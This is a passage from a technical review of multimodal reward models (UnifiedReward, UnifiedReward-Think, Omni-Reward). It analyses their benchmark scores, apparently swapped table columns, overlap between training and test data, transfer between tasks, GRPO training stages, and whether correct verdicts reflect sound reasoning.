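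Wang and colleagues found no other judge of answers about videos to compare with and tested only versions of their own model. UnifiedReward scored 84.0%, and the untrained base model scored 48.2%. However, their overview of earlier reward models lists IXC-2.5-Reward as able to judge video answers.

The developers have since moved to newer base models. The revised paper includes versions built on Qwen2.5-VL, which are stronger than the original. In September 2025 they released UnifiedReward 2.0 in four sizes, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. It gives each generated image or video separate scores for fidelity to the prompt, coherence and style. A month later they added models for judging edited images, trained on about 700,000 examples of image generation and editing. Their Hugging Face account, CodeGoat24, also lists versions built on Qwen3-VL. If one of these models outperforms an older specialist,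 the reason could as easily be the better base model as training on several tasks. The experiments on LLaVA-OneVision-7B are more informative about transfer because they keep the base model the same and change the training data.

### Conflicting scores on VL-RewardBench

Papers report different VL-RewardBench scores for UnifiedReward, which affects how to read the transfer experiments. The later UnifiedReward-Think paper reports much higher accuracy on general pairs than the original paper does, and much lower accuracy on hallucination. The last column of the table gives overall accuracy recalculated from the three category scores and the number of pairs in each category.

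| Paper | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro | Overall, as printed | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 60.6 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 62.6 |
| *Learning What Matters* | 76.2 | 58.6 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 62.8 |

The original paper most likely swapped the general and hallucination columns. Swapping them back gives scores close to those in the other two papers and lowers the recalculated overall accuracy to 63.2%. However, the reasoning scores still differ by almost five points, and neither UnifiedReward paper's printed overall figure is consistent with its category scores. Only the figures in *Learning What Matters* are consistent with one another.

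If the columns were swapped, UnifiedReward gets about 58% of the hallucination pairs right, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o, so it trails by about nine points instead of leading by more than ten. Its overall accuracy would also be lower, at about 63% compared with GPT-4o's 65.8%. Macro accuracy is the safest figure to use because it is the same in either column order, and the values in all three papers are within 0.1 points of each other.

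UnifiedReward may also have trained on material from the test. Li and colleagues drew pairs for VL-RewardBench from several public datasets, including VLFeedback and RLHF-V, which also supplied pairs for LLaVA-Critic's training data. Such overlap can raise scores substantially. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the released benchmark also appear in the training set of RLAIF-V, another of the benchmark's sources. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, while models that had never seen the data scored 60% to 64%. On the remaining pairs, the fine-tuned models had no lead. Overlap could have raised UnifiedReward's score too, but it is a poor explanation for transfer, because the single-task version trained on the same LLaVA-Critic examples and still scored below 50%.

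### What happened when the researchers added tasks

To test whether learning one task helps with another, Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of LLaVA-OneVision-7B on different parts of the data. For each test, they trained one copy on only the matching task and two more copies each on that task plus one other. They trained the full model on all four tasks. In the table, "other kind" means adding understanding to generation or the reverse, within the same medium (images or video). "Other medium" means adding video to images or the reverse, within the same kind of task. Scores on generated images and videos exclude ties.

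| Test | Base model | Own task only | Plus other kind | Plus other medium | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall as printed | 29.6 | 47.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 66.1 |
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 36.5 | 46.8 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| ShareGPTVideo | 48.2 | 74.2 | 78.6 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| GenAI-Bench images | 53.2 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| GenAI-Bench videos | 51.4 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
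| VideoGen-RewardBench | 50.2 | 62.4 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 79.3 |

Adding data from other tasks raised the score in every case. On every test except ShareGPTVideo, data for the same kind of task (generation or understanding) in the other medium helped more than data for the other kind of task. The difference is largest on VideoGen-RewardBench, where image-generation data added 8.3 points and video-understanding data added 2.5. The image-generation set is about a third larger, which may account for part of this. But judging videos is also clearly more like judging images than like judging written answers, so image-generation data would be expected to help more.

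Some of the gains from combining generation and understanding data are small enough to be due to chance. Adding understanding data raised the score on the image part of GenAI-Bench by 1.9 points, but that test has too few votes to establish a difference that small. The 2.5-point gain on VideoGen-RewardBench is more reliable because the test is much larger, though training with a different random seed might have given a somewhat different result.

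Adding both understanding tasks to a model trained on both generation tasks raised its score on VideoGen-RewardBench from 70.7% to 79.3%, and its scores on GenAI-Bench by 3.3 points for images and 3.6 for videos. In the other direction, adding both generation tasks to both understanding tasks raised macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 55.1% to 66.5%, and accuracy on ShareGPTVideo from 76.6% to 84.0%. These are the paper's largest gains from adding one kind of task to the other, but in each case the model trained on all four tasks also had about 100,000 to 135,000 more training examples.

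The gains are measured against weak baselines. The copy trained only on generated images scored 64.0%, below PickScore's 67.2% and HPSv2's 68.4%, though both of those models learned from roughly ten times as many examples. The copy trained only on generated videos scored 62.4% on VideoGen-RewardBench, compared with VideoReward's 73.9%. Many kinds of extra data might have improved scores this low. A specialist already trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain much less from other tasks.

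VL-RewardBench used four small VLMs to filter its general and hallucination pairs. One was a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, UnifiedReward's base model, so the base model starts well below 50% on these pairs by design. Any training that changed its answers, even to random guesses, would raise its score toward 50%.

The first gains on VL-RewardBench could be of this sort. With image-understanding data alone, the model scored 47.6% and 38.3% on the two filtered categories. After image-generation data were added, it scored 49.8% and 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On the 318 unfiltered reasoning pairs, the base model scored 57.1%, the understanding-only model 54.5% and the two-task model 58.1%, and differences this small could easily be chance. The rise in overall accuracy from 47.4% to 50.4% is therefore weak evidence that learning to judge generated images helps a model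 judge answers. The full model's 60.6% and 78.4% on the filtered categories are much harder to dismiss, since random guessing would not produce them.

### Was it the variety or the amount?

The full model trained on 236,000 examples, and the image-understanding model on 50,000. More examples usually mean more training steps, so the full model might have done better because it trained for longer. In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues tested this by training the image-understanding model for as many steps as the full one. The extra training on the same data made very little difference. The model's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 49.0%, against 66.1% for the full model.

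This rules out the number of steps as the main cause, but the models still trained on different numbers of distinct examples. The single-task model went through its 50,000 examples almost five times as often to fill the extra steps, and a model learns less from repeated examples than from new ones. The fair comparison would be a model trained on 236,000 different examples of answers about images.

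LLaVA-Critic offers a partial substitute because it was trained on the whole dataset from which Wang and colleagues took their 50,000 examples. In their tests, its macro accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 46.8% for the model trained on the smaller sample, so more than doubling the number of distinct examples seems to have gained nothing. The training settings were not identical, and Li and colleagues measured a higher overall accuracy, 52.9%, when LLaVA-Critic rated answers one at a time. Still, more data from this source would probably not have brought the single-task model near 66%.

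Data from other sources might also have improved UnifiedReward's judgment of image understanding. IXC-2.5-Reward reached 70.0% on judging answers about images without training on generated pictures, using a wider range of written answers and a different base model. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that data from other tasks can make up for a narrow set of understanding data, which is a weaker claim than saying that judging generation and judging understanding strengthen each other.

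A better test of variety is a run with only 10,000 examples for each of the four tasks. The total of 40,000 is smaller than the dataset used for any of the single-task models, so a larger dataset can't explain an improvement. This model scored 58.1% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 47.4% for the model trained on five times as many examples of answers about images. This is the paper's clearest evidence that training on other tasks helps a model judge written answers.

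The same run was less encouraging for generated images, scoring 62.1% on GenAI-Bench against 64.0% for the model trained only on generated images. The mixed run had about a seventh as many image-generation examples, so coming within two points might mean that the other tasks helped. To find out, the researchers would need to train a model on those 10,000 image-generation examples alone. Without that comparison, the other tasks could have helped somewhat, made no difference, or done a little harm.

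With 30,000 examples per task, the mixed model beat all four single-task models on their own tests, although each of those was trained on at least 50,000 examples of its task. Data from other tasks can thus replace much of the data for the task being tested. But the mixed model was trained on 120,000 examples in total, more than any single-task model. Because it was trained on all four tasks together, the result also does not separate transfer between generation and understanding from transfer between images and video.

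None of these runs shows why a mixture helps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks share visual skills, such as reading a picture closely. Practice with varied prompts might instead make the model better at comparing any two things and less likely to rely on shortcuts such as choosing the longer answer. BaseReward reports that preferences between text-only answers can improve judgments about images, even though comparing those answers takes no visual skill. Training on a mixture with text-only comparisons in place of generated pictures would help distinguish the two explanations.

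### When more data from other tasks hurt

The revised paper also reports a case of negative transfer. In a test with unequal amounts of data, adding examples from other tasks lowered accuracy in judging generated videos from 71.5% to 69.8%. Wang and colleagues had already named the uneven data mix as a limitation and expected a more balanced set to give more consistent results.

The size of the drop depends on which video test the scores come from, and the revised paper almost certainly mislabels that test in its table of transfer results. The table's "GenAI Video" column gives 50.2% for the base model, 62.4% for the model trained only on generated videos and 79.3% for the full model. Elsewhere, the paper reports these as scores on VideoGen-RewardBench without ties, and gives 51.4%, 69.4% and 77.2% for GenAI-Bench. Joint training therefore improved the GenAI-Bench score by 7.8 points over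 training only on generated videos, not by the 16.9 points the column suggests.

If the scores in the imbalance test are also from VideoGen-RewardBench, both are far above the single-task model's 62.4%. The other tasks would then have helped a great deal overall, and too much of their data would have slightly reduced the gain. If the scores are from GenAI-Bench, where the single-task model scored 69.4%, the extra data removed nearly all the benefit of joint training. But GenAI-Bench has only about 1,100 video votes, so the 1.7-point drop could be due to chance.

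## UnifiedReward-Think: reasoning before judging

When UnifiedReward explains a choice between two outputs, the explanation comes after the verdict and so cannot improve it. To make UnifiedReward-Think, Wang and colleagues trained the finished UnifiedReward model to write a long comparison of the two outputs before choosing one.

UnifiedReward-Think is based on two hypotheses. The first is that written reasoning makes a reward model's verdicts more accurate. The second is that a model that has learned to reason this way also judges better when it gives only a verdict. If the second is right, developers could get much of the benefit of reasoning without waiting for the model to write it out.

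The reasoning follows a fixed pattern. For two generated images, the model scores each one out of 10 on semantic consistency (how well it matches the caption), aesthetics and authenticity (how real it looks), then picks the image with the higher total. Given a caption about a boy eating ramen in a restaurant, the model gave one picture 9, 8 and 9 and the other 8, 7 and 7, so it picked the first, 26 to 22. For videos, temporal coherence replaces aesthetics. For written answers, the criteria are semantic accuracy, factual correctness and clarity.

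The criteria count equally, so two-thirds of an image's total score depends on how it looks, and two-thirds of an answer's depends on whether it is right. This lets one model apply different standards to generation and understanding.

### The three training stages

Preference datasets rarely include long explanations, and paying people to write thousands of them would be expensive. Wang and colleagues assumed that a VLM can already reason at length and only needs to learn how to do so when judging.

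The first stage, the cold start, teaches the reasoning format. The researchers gave GPT-4o labeled pairs of generated images, and it wrote its reasoning and a verdict for each pair. They kept the 5,000 responses whose verdicts matched the labels and trained UnifiedReward to reproduce them, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. This stage included no videos or written answers.

In the second stage, called rejection sampling, the model wrote reasoning and a verdict for pairs from all four tasks, including 30,000 pairs of answers about images, 17,000 pairs of answers about videos and 15,700 pairs of generated videos. The researchers discarded every response with a wrong verdict and trained the model on the rest.

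The pairs that the model got wrong went into the third stage, GRPO, where the model wrote eight responses for each pair. This stage was by far the most demanding. It ran on 64 GPUs, while the first two stages used eight of a faster type.

### How GRPO scores the responses

Each response can earn two rewards. The format reward $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the response has its reasoning and its verdict inside the correct tags, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise. The total is

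$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{acc}}$$

GRPO converts these totals into advantages. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \text{mean}(R^{(1)}, \dots, R^{(N)})}{\text{std}(R^{(1)}, \dots, R^{(N)})}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage applies to the whole response, including every sentence of the reasoning.

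Suppose all eight responses have the right format and three have the right verdict. The three correct responses get a reward of 2 and the other five get 1, for an average of 1.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of $(2 - 1.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each wrong one has $(1 - 1.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. The format reward doesn't affect these advantages because it adds 1 to every response's reward. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rare.

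If all eight responses are correct, they all earn the average reward of 2, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which reasoning works. (In practice, software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens often with easy pairs. A model that is right 95% of the time on a pair will get all eight responses right about two-thirds of the time, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. Removing easy pairs before GRPO avoids generating eight long responses that usually teach the model nothing.

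A group in which all eight are wrong also provides no training signal. The most useful pairs are those the model got wrong in the second stage but can sometimes get right.

Selecting the model's mistakes also selects mistakes in the labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the model picks the truly better output 80% of the time. It will disagree with the label on 23% of pairs: 19% where the model is wrong and 4% where the label is wrong. About one in six of the pairs sent to GRPO would have a wrong label, over three times the original rate.

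### Results after each stage

The table gives accuracy in percent, excluding ties for generated images and videos. The last two rows show a version trained with GRPO but without reasoning, and the final model when it gives only a verdict.

| Version | VL-RewardBench, overall as printed | VL-RewardBench, macro | GenAI-Bench images | GenAI-Bench videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
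| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 66.6 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| After the cold start | 66.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO (UnifiedReward-Think) | 73.8 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| UnifiedReward plus GRPO, no reasoning | 69.0 | 67.4 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, verdict only | 73.1 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |

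The complete training raised accuracy on every test. On VL-RewardBench, the final model reached a macro accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning for the cold start, and 70.0% for IXC-2.5-Reward, the specialist that had outscored UnifiedReward.

Accuracy rose more during rejection sampling than during GRPO on every test in the table, although Wang and colleagues credit GRPO with the largest gains. But part of that rise only recovered what the model had lost in the cold start. After rejection sampling, the model scored 1.7 points higher than the original UnifiedReward on GenAI-Bench videos, and GRPO then added 3.4. For generated images, the cold start and rejection sampling together added 1.1 points, and GRPO added 0.5.

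The printed overall scores for VL-RewardBench understate GRPO's contribution. Like UnifiedReward's, they don't match the category scores. Weighting the category scores by the number of pairs in each category gives 62.6% for UnifiedReward, and 61.7%, 66.9% and 71.8% for UnifiedReward-Think after its three training stages. This makes GRPO's gain 4.9 points instead of 1.7, almost as large as the 5.2 points from rejection sampling.

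The model improved much more at judging answers about images than at judging generated images. Macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose by 5.7 points from start to finish, while accuracy on GenAI-Bench images rose by only 1.6 points, a difference of at most 27 votes. For generated videos, accuracy rose by 5.1 points on GenAI-Bench but only 1.2 on the much larger VideoGen-RewardBench. The stage-by-stage results do not cover answers about videos.

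Wang and colleagues consider the large gain on understanding tasks intuitive, since reasoning about a picture mainly deepens the model's understanding of it. The category scores support this most clearly for hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%, or about 109 more correct out of 749. The model judged only about three more pairs correctly in each of the general and reasoning categories. So written reasoning seems to have helped the model check statements against an image, but there is little sign that it helped with the questions that need the most reasoning.

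The tests may explain part of the difference. The filtered hallucination pairs left a lot of room for improvement, while the doubtful votes in GenAI-Bench limit how much even a better judge can gain on generated images.

### Judging with the reasoning turned off

To test the second hypothesis, Wang and colleagues had the final model give its verdict without reasoning first. Its macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell only from 72.3% to 71.3%, so it kept 4.7 of the 5.7 points it had gained. It also kept 4.4 of 5.1 points on GenAI-Bench videos and about half of a small gain on VideoGen-RewardBench.

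This result supports the second hypothesis more than the first. Writing out the reasoning when judging added a point or less on every test. Most of the improvement came from the training and appeared whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning during the test.

The gains might come from the extra training rather than from reasoning. The control for this, a version trained with GRPO but without reasoning, gained much less, reaching a macro accuracy of 67.4%. But it seems to have gone straight from UnifiedReward to GRPO, without the supervised training of the first two stages. A fairer comparison would also put a verdict-only model through rejection sampling.

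GRPO also gets less training signal when responses contain only a verdict. If the model gives the right verdict a probability of 5%, about two-thirds of its groups of eight responses will be entirely wrong and provide no signal. Reasoning lets the model approach a pair in several ways, some of which may lead to the other verdict, so part of its benefit may be that it gives GRPO more varied responses to compare.

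*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models for image editing, gives stronger support for the second hypothesis. Its model judges an edit with a scoring layer and writes nothing, but during training the same network also learned from 200,000 GPT-5 examples to write critiques of the edits. This raised accuracy on an editing benchmark from 79.2% to 85.1%. Training on short descriptions of the images instead of critiques gave 82.3%.

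The researchers also shuffled the critiques so that each was paired with the wrong edit, and accuracy fell to 68.3%. The images, preference labels and model design were the same in every run, so the improvement depended on the content of each edit's critique. This supports the idea that learning to explain judgments can improve verdicts given without explanation, at least for one generation task.

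A smaller result supports the same conclusion. *RefReward-SR* (2026), a reward model for methods that sharpen low-resolution images, normally reasons before it gives a score. The paper reports very similar performance when the developers insert an empty reasoning section to make the model score directly.

### Transfer from the image-only cold start

The cold start used only generated images, but the model could then write usable reasoning about videos and written answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small set of image examples is enough to teach the format for all the tasks. They explain this by treating a video as a series of images, which makes sense for generated videos but does not explain why the format carried over to written answers.

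The format transferred, but there is no sign that judgment improved. After the cold start, accuracy was lower on every test in the table. It fell by 2.3 points even on generated images, the task that the examples came from. Macro accuracy on answers about images fell by 0.6 points, which is small enough to be chance.

The later gains don't show whether learning to reason about generated images helps a model judge written answers, because rejection sampling and GRPO used data from all four tasks. UnifiedReward had also been trained on all four before the cold start, so it could already judge written answers and only had to learn to write out its reasoning first. A direct test would be to run all three stages on generated images alone and then measure accuracy on written answers. Running them on written answers alone would test transfer in the other direction.

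### Does a correct verdict mean the reasoning was sound?

All three stages depend on checking verdicts. The researchers filtered GPT-4o's responses, and then the model's own, by whether the verdict was correct. GRPO then rewards correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues recognize that a model can write plausible reasoning and still reach its verdict by a shortcut. They argue that scoring each criterion and adding up the scores prevents this because the verdict has to follow from the totals, which would make a correct verdict evidence of sound reasoning.

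One weakness is that neither reward checks the totals. A response could score the second image higher, choose the first, and still receive the full reward if the label favors the first.

Even when the totals and verdict agree, the scores may have little to do with the images, because the model could pick a winner first and then choose scores to fit. In the ramen example, it marked the second picture down on all three criteria partly because of the focus on the boy's face. That criticism may be fair, or the model may have repeated it to justify a choice it had already made.

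Another problem is that a model can easily guess correctly, since there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose it reasons soundly about 60% of pairs and gets all of those right, while its reasoning about the other 40% is worthless and it gets half of those right by luck. Its accuracy will be 80%, but a quarter of its correct verdicts will come with worthless reasoning, which GRPO would also reward.

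The accuracy reward also depends on the labels being correct. On some of the pairs that ChatGPT labeled from captions, a model that looked closely at the video could judge correctly and still lose the reward because the label was wrong.

Two studies of judges that compare text-only answers suggest that these judges often reach correct verdicts through flawed reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human-written ones and estimated the rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques at 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. This mismatch was rare in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by luck. Some critiques counted as flawed may have made valid points that the human annotator did not mention.

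The other study, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured how many of the reasons given by human experts also appeared in a judge's reasoning. The share fell from 25% to 21% when GRPO rewarded only verdicts, but rose to 37% when GRPO also rewarded reasons that matched the experts'. With rewards for verdicts alone, the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. UnifiedReward-Think has to score both outputs on every criterion, which may discourage one-sided praise, but its rewards do not discourage vague or false reasons.

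*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that multimodal models have the same problem when they answer questions themselves, frequently giving a correct answer after reasoning that supports a different one or fails to justify it.

### Rationale Matters: testing the criteria on another judge

In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested part of a judge's reasoning separately from its verdict. Their reward model compares written answers about images. It lists criteria for each pair of answers, assesses both answers against them, and then gives a verdict. A second model, called a proxy, receives the image, the question, both answers and the criteria, but not the assessment or the verdict. The criteria pass if the proxy also picks the right answer.

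This check is part of the GRPO reward. The reward model gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 point for a wrong one. It gains or loses another point depending on the proxy's verdict, and gains half a point for correct formatting. The proxy does not change during this training. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the best proxy had learned from 5,000 examples of how to apply criteria.

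Adding the proxy raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.17% to 75.22%, or about 38 more correct verdicts out of 1,247. On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 85.28% to 85.62%. For MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, the paper gives two different scores for the model trained without a proxy, 82.94% and 80.59%. The score with the proxy is 82.94%, so there was either no gain or a gain of 2.35 points.

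Qiu and colleagues also tried existing reward models as the proxy, including UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench after training with each proxy.

| Proxy used in training | Accuracy of the resulting reward model |
|---|---|
| None | 72.17 |
| Proxy trained on examples only | 75.22 |
| The same proxy after further reinforcement learning | 73.38 |
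| UnifiedReward | 74.98 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.14 |
| R1-Reward | 73.54 |

Qiu and colleagues found that UnifiedReward-Think was a less useful proxy than the older model it was built from, even though it judges more accurately. Their own proxy also became less useful after reinforcement learning on verdicts. They suggest that rewarding only verdicts teaches a model to reach correct verdicts through inconsistent reasoning, which makes it worse at following someone else's criteria.

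That explanation fits the results, but the evidence is indirect. The scores are for the models trained with each proxy, and the gap between UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think is about 23 pairs. UnifiedReward-Think had also learned to use its own criteria, so it may have been worse at applying a list from another model. The experiment did not examine whether UnifiedReward-Think's reasoning about its own verdicts was sound, and it included no generated images or videos.

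Another experiment is more favorable to training on verdicts alone. Qiu and colleagues gave criteria from different models to judges that had taken no part in the training. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 43.30% on VL-RewardBench with its own criteria and 66.37% with criteria from the reward model trained without a proxy. Training that model with the proxy raised the judge's score only to 66.80%. The corresponding scores for UnifiedReward were 63.56%, 67.84% and 69.86%.

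A model can learn to write criteria that help other judges even when its reinforcement learning rewards only verdicts and formatting. Its cold start, which used 10,000 examples from a much larger model, may partly explain this.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the criteria are fair, either. The model sees both answers before it writes the criteria, so it could choose ones that favor the answer it already prefers, and a proxy following them would tend to pick the same answer. The test can catch vague or misleading criteria, but not criteria written to justify a correct guess.

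### Ties and the cost of reasoning

UnifiedReward-Think always has to choose a winner. Wang and colleagues deliberately left ties out of the training data so that the model would detect small differences between good outputs and give decisive verdicts for reinforcement learning. They don't report the model's accuracy with ties included when it reasons. When it gives only a verdict, it trails UnifiedReward on all three generation tests with ties included: 54.1% versus 54.8% on GenAI-Bench images, 57.8% versus 60.7% on GenAI-Bench videos, and 64.9% versus 66.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench.

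Forcing a choice between two outputs is useful only when one is better. If people consider two videos equally good, a forced choice adds noise to the training data of any model that learns from it. The scoring format could have allowed ties, since two outputs can get the same total, but the reward model was never trained on an example where a tie was correct.

The model also learned only to compare pairs. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted it to rate single images, and its ratings predicted human preferences less well than UnifiedReward's. Comparing every pair in a group of eight images takes 28 verdicts, instead of the eight needed to rate each image once.

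Each of those verdicts takes longer if the model reasons first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but do not report how much longer. Measurements on text-only judges give a rough idea. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge took 0.12 seconds to give a direct verdict and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, about 230 times as long. *Think Twice* (2025) reports 9.5 seconds per comparison for another judge of that size, and argues that the delay matters less when judging and training run in parallel. Running them in parallel can shorten the wait but does not reduce the computation that the reasoning requires.

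On the published tests, reasoning before judging raises UnifiedReward-Think's accuracy by at most one point over a direct verdict. A developer who needs millions of verdicts would probably do better to turn the reasoning off and save the computation. The reasoning is easier to justify when a person will read the explanation, although the explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is correct.

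## Omni-Reward: separate and joint training compared across nine tasks

Joint training may have helped UnifiedReward mainly because its single-task versions had little data, at most 69,000 examples each. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin and colleagues compared separate and joint training with up to 161,000 examples for a single task. On the tasks that joint training was meant to combine, the model trained on everything judged about as well as two specialists, one for written answers and one for generated pictures and videos.

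Jin and colleagues released the project in October 2025. It consists of the benchmark Omni-RewardBench, a training set called Omni-RewardData, and two reward models.

### A written criterion for every comparison

Omni-RewardBench has 3,725 comparisons across nine tasks. In four tasks, the judge compares written answers to a text-only question or to a question about an image, a video or a sound clip. In the other five, it compares generated images, videos, sound clips, 3D objects or edited images. The judge sees each 3D object as a set of pictures from several angles, so an ordinary VLM can judge it. Only models that accept sound can do the two audio tasks.

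Each comparison comes with a written criterion that determines which answer is better. One example pairs a painting with a question about the techniques it uses to convey emotion. One answer names swirling brushstrokes and the contrast of blue and yellow, while the other compares the painting to a restless dream. The first is better if the criterion is technical accuracy in art history, and the second is better if it is emotional resonance, for a commentary at a public exhibition. A reward model that applies one fixed standard will get one of these two verdicts wrong.

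Changing the criterion can also turn a win into a tie. For a prompt for a hyperrealistic man and woman made of clay, one picture wins when the criterion is whether the couple seem to interact, but the two tie when it is whether the material is clearly clay.

Three of the paper's authors, all PhD students, wrote the criteria and labeled the pairs. They threw out 23% of the examples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they could not agree on the label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.701.

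Each pair of generated images is compared on 7.6 criteria on average, so the 509 image comparisons probably involve only about 70 different pairs. Scores on this task are therefore less certain than they would be with 509 different pairs.

The criteria make the test harder. Jin and colleagues first recorded each judge's preference without a criterion, then measured its accuracy with one. When the label under the criterion contradicted the judge's initial preference, accuracy was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that drop may have little to do with the criteria, because these pairs include some that are difficult for the judge with or without a criterion.

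### The training data and the two models

Omni-RewardData has about 317,000 preference pairs: 74,000 with text-only answers, 161,000 with answers about images, 70,000 with generated images and 12,000 with generated videos. It has no pairs for the benchmark's other five tasks: answers about video, answers about audio, generated audio, generated 3D objects and image editing.

About 248,000 of the pairs come from existing datasets and have no criterion. The other 69,000 also come from existing datasets, but the researchers had GPT-4o write a criterion that favored one of the two outputs. Three other models then checked that the label followed from the criterion. None of these pairs involve video.

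The main model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, is a discriminative model built on MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images, video and sound. It adds a scoring layer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the parts that process images and sound stay frozen. Any criterion goes into the model's instructions, so the same picture can get different scores under different criteria.

Omni-RewardModel-R1 is a generative model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that writes out its reasoning before picking the better output. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 10,000 pairs, about 3% of the data. Without ties, it averages 69.71% on the seven tasks that don't involve audio, compared with 74.47% for Omni-RewardModel-BT. This difference is weak evidence about scoring layers and reasoning in general, because the two models also differ in base model and amount of training data.

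On VL-RewardBench, an older benchmark, Omni-RewardModel-BT has an overall accuracy of 76.3%, which the paper describes as state of the art. Its macro accuracy is 66.8%, almost the same as UnifiedReward's and below IXC-2.5-Reward's 70.0%. The overall figure is higher because the model scores 89.3% on the hallucination pairs. It may have seen some of these pairs in training, since its training data include 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, which overlaps with the benchmark.

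### Separate and joint training

To test the effect of mixing the data, Jin and colleagues trained separate versions of MiniCPM-o-2.6 on the text-only answers, on the answers about images, and on the generated images and videos together. The table compares the second version (the understanding specialist) and the third (the generation specialist) with the untrained model and the model trained on all the data. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first with ties and then without.

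| Task | Untrained model | Understanding specialist | Generation specialist | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only answers | 61.39 / 74.04 | 74.54 / 85.79 | 52.28 / 59.84 | 75.30 / 85.79 |
| Answers about images | 51.89 / 66.05 | 59.62 / 73.72 | 45.83 / 55.35 | 60.23 / 72.79 |
| Answers about videos | 60.95 / 71.58 | 66.82 / 77.89 | 51.47 / 59.74 | 68.85 / 79.47 |
| Answers about audio | 60.50 / 69.76 | 69.75 / 74.25 | 59.38 / 63.47 | 70.59 / 75.45 |
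| Generated images | 47.35 / 58.50 | 41.45 / 47.62 | 58.93 / 67.80 | 58.35 / 67.12 |
| Generated videos | 39.70 / 61.16 | 48.77 / 54.94 | 64.84 / 73.61 | 64.08 / 72.75 |
| Generated audio | 21.90 / 54.80 | 61.31 / 63.64 | 56.93 / 58.84 | 63.99 / 66.41 |
| 3D objects | 37.09 / 54.92 | 51.00 / 57.95 | 67.55 / 77.27 | 67.88 / 77.65 |
| Edited images | 39.30 / 48.79 | 56.33 / 61.35 | 60.26 / 65.70 | 58.95 / 65.70 |
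| Average | 46.67 / 62.18 | 58.84 / 66.35 | 57.50 / 64.62 | 65.36 / 73.68 |

The joint model performs about as well as each specialist on the tasks that specialist trained for. When ties are included, it leads the understanding specialist by 0.6 points on answers about images and trails the generation specialist by 0.6 points on generated images. When ties are excluded, it trails slightly on both tasks and on generated videos. Each of these gaps is three or four comparisons out of more than 400, far too few to be meaningful.

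Each specialist does very poorly on the other's task. Without ties, the understanding specialist gets 47.62% of the image comparisons right, which is no better than guessing. The generation specialist gets 55.35% on answers about images, almost the same as HPSv2, but it doesn't have HPSv2's input limits, so in its case the low score comes from what it learned to judge.

Jin and colleagues conclude, in the paper and in the slides for their April 2026 conference talk, that training on a single type of data brings only marginal improvements, while mixed data generalize significantly better. This is true of the averages, where the joint model leads both specialists by about seven points or more. But each specialist's average includes the tasks it wasn't trained on, so a model trained on both kinds of task will have a higher average even if neither kind of data helps with the other's tasks.

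It is fairer to compare the joint model with the two specialists used together, with the understanding specialist judging all written answers and the generation specialist judging everything else. Together, the specialists would average 64.36% with ties and 72.76% without, about one point below the joint model. Most of that gap comes from generated audio. On the other eight tasks, the joint model leads by an average of 0.2 points with ties and 0.1 without.

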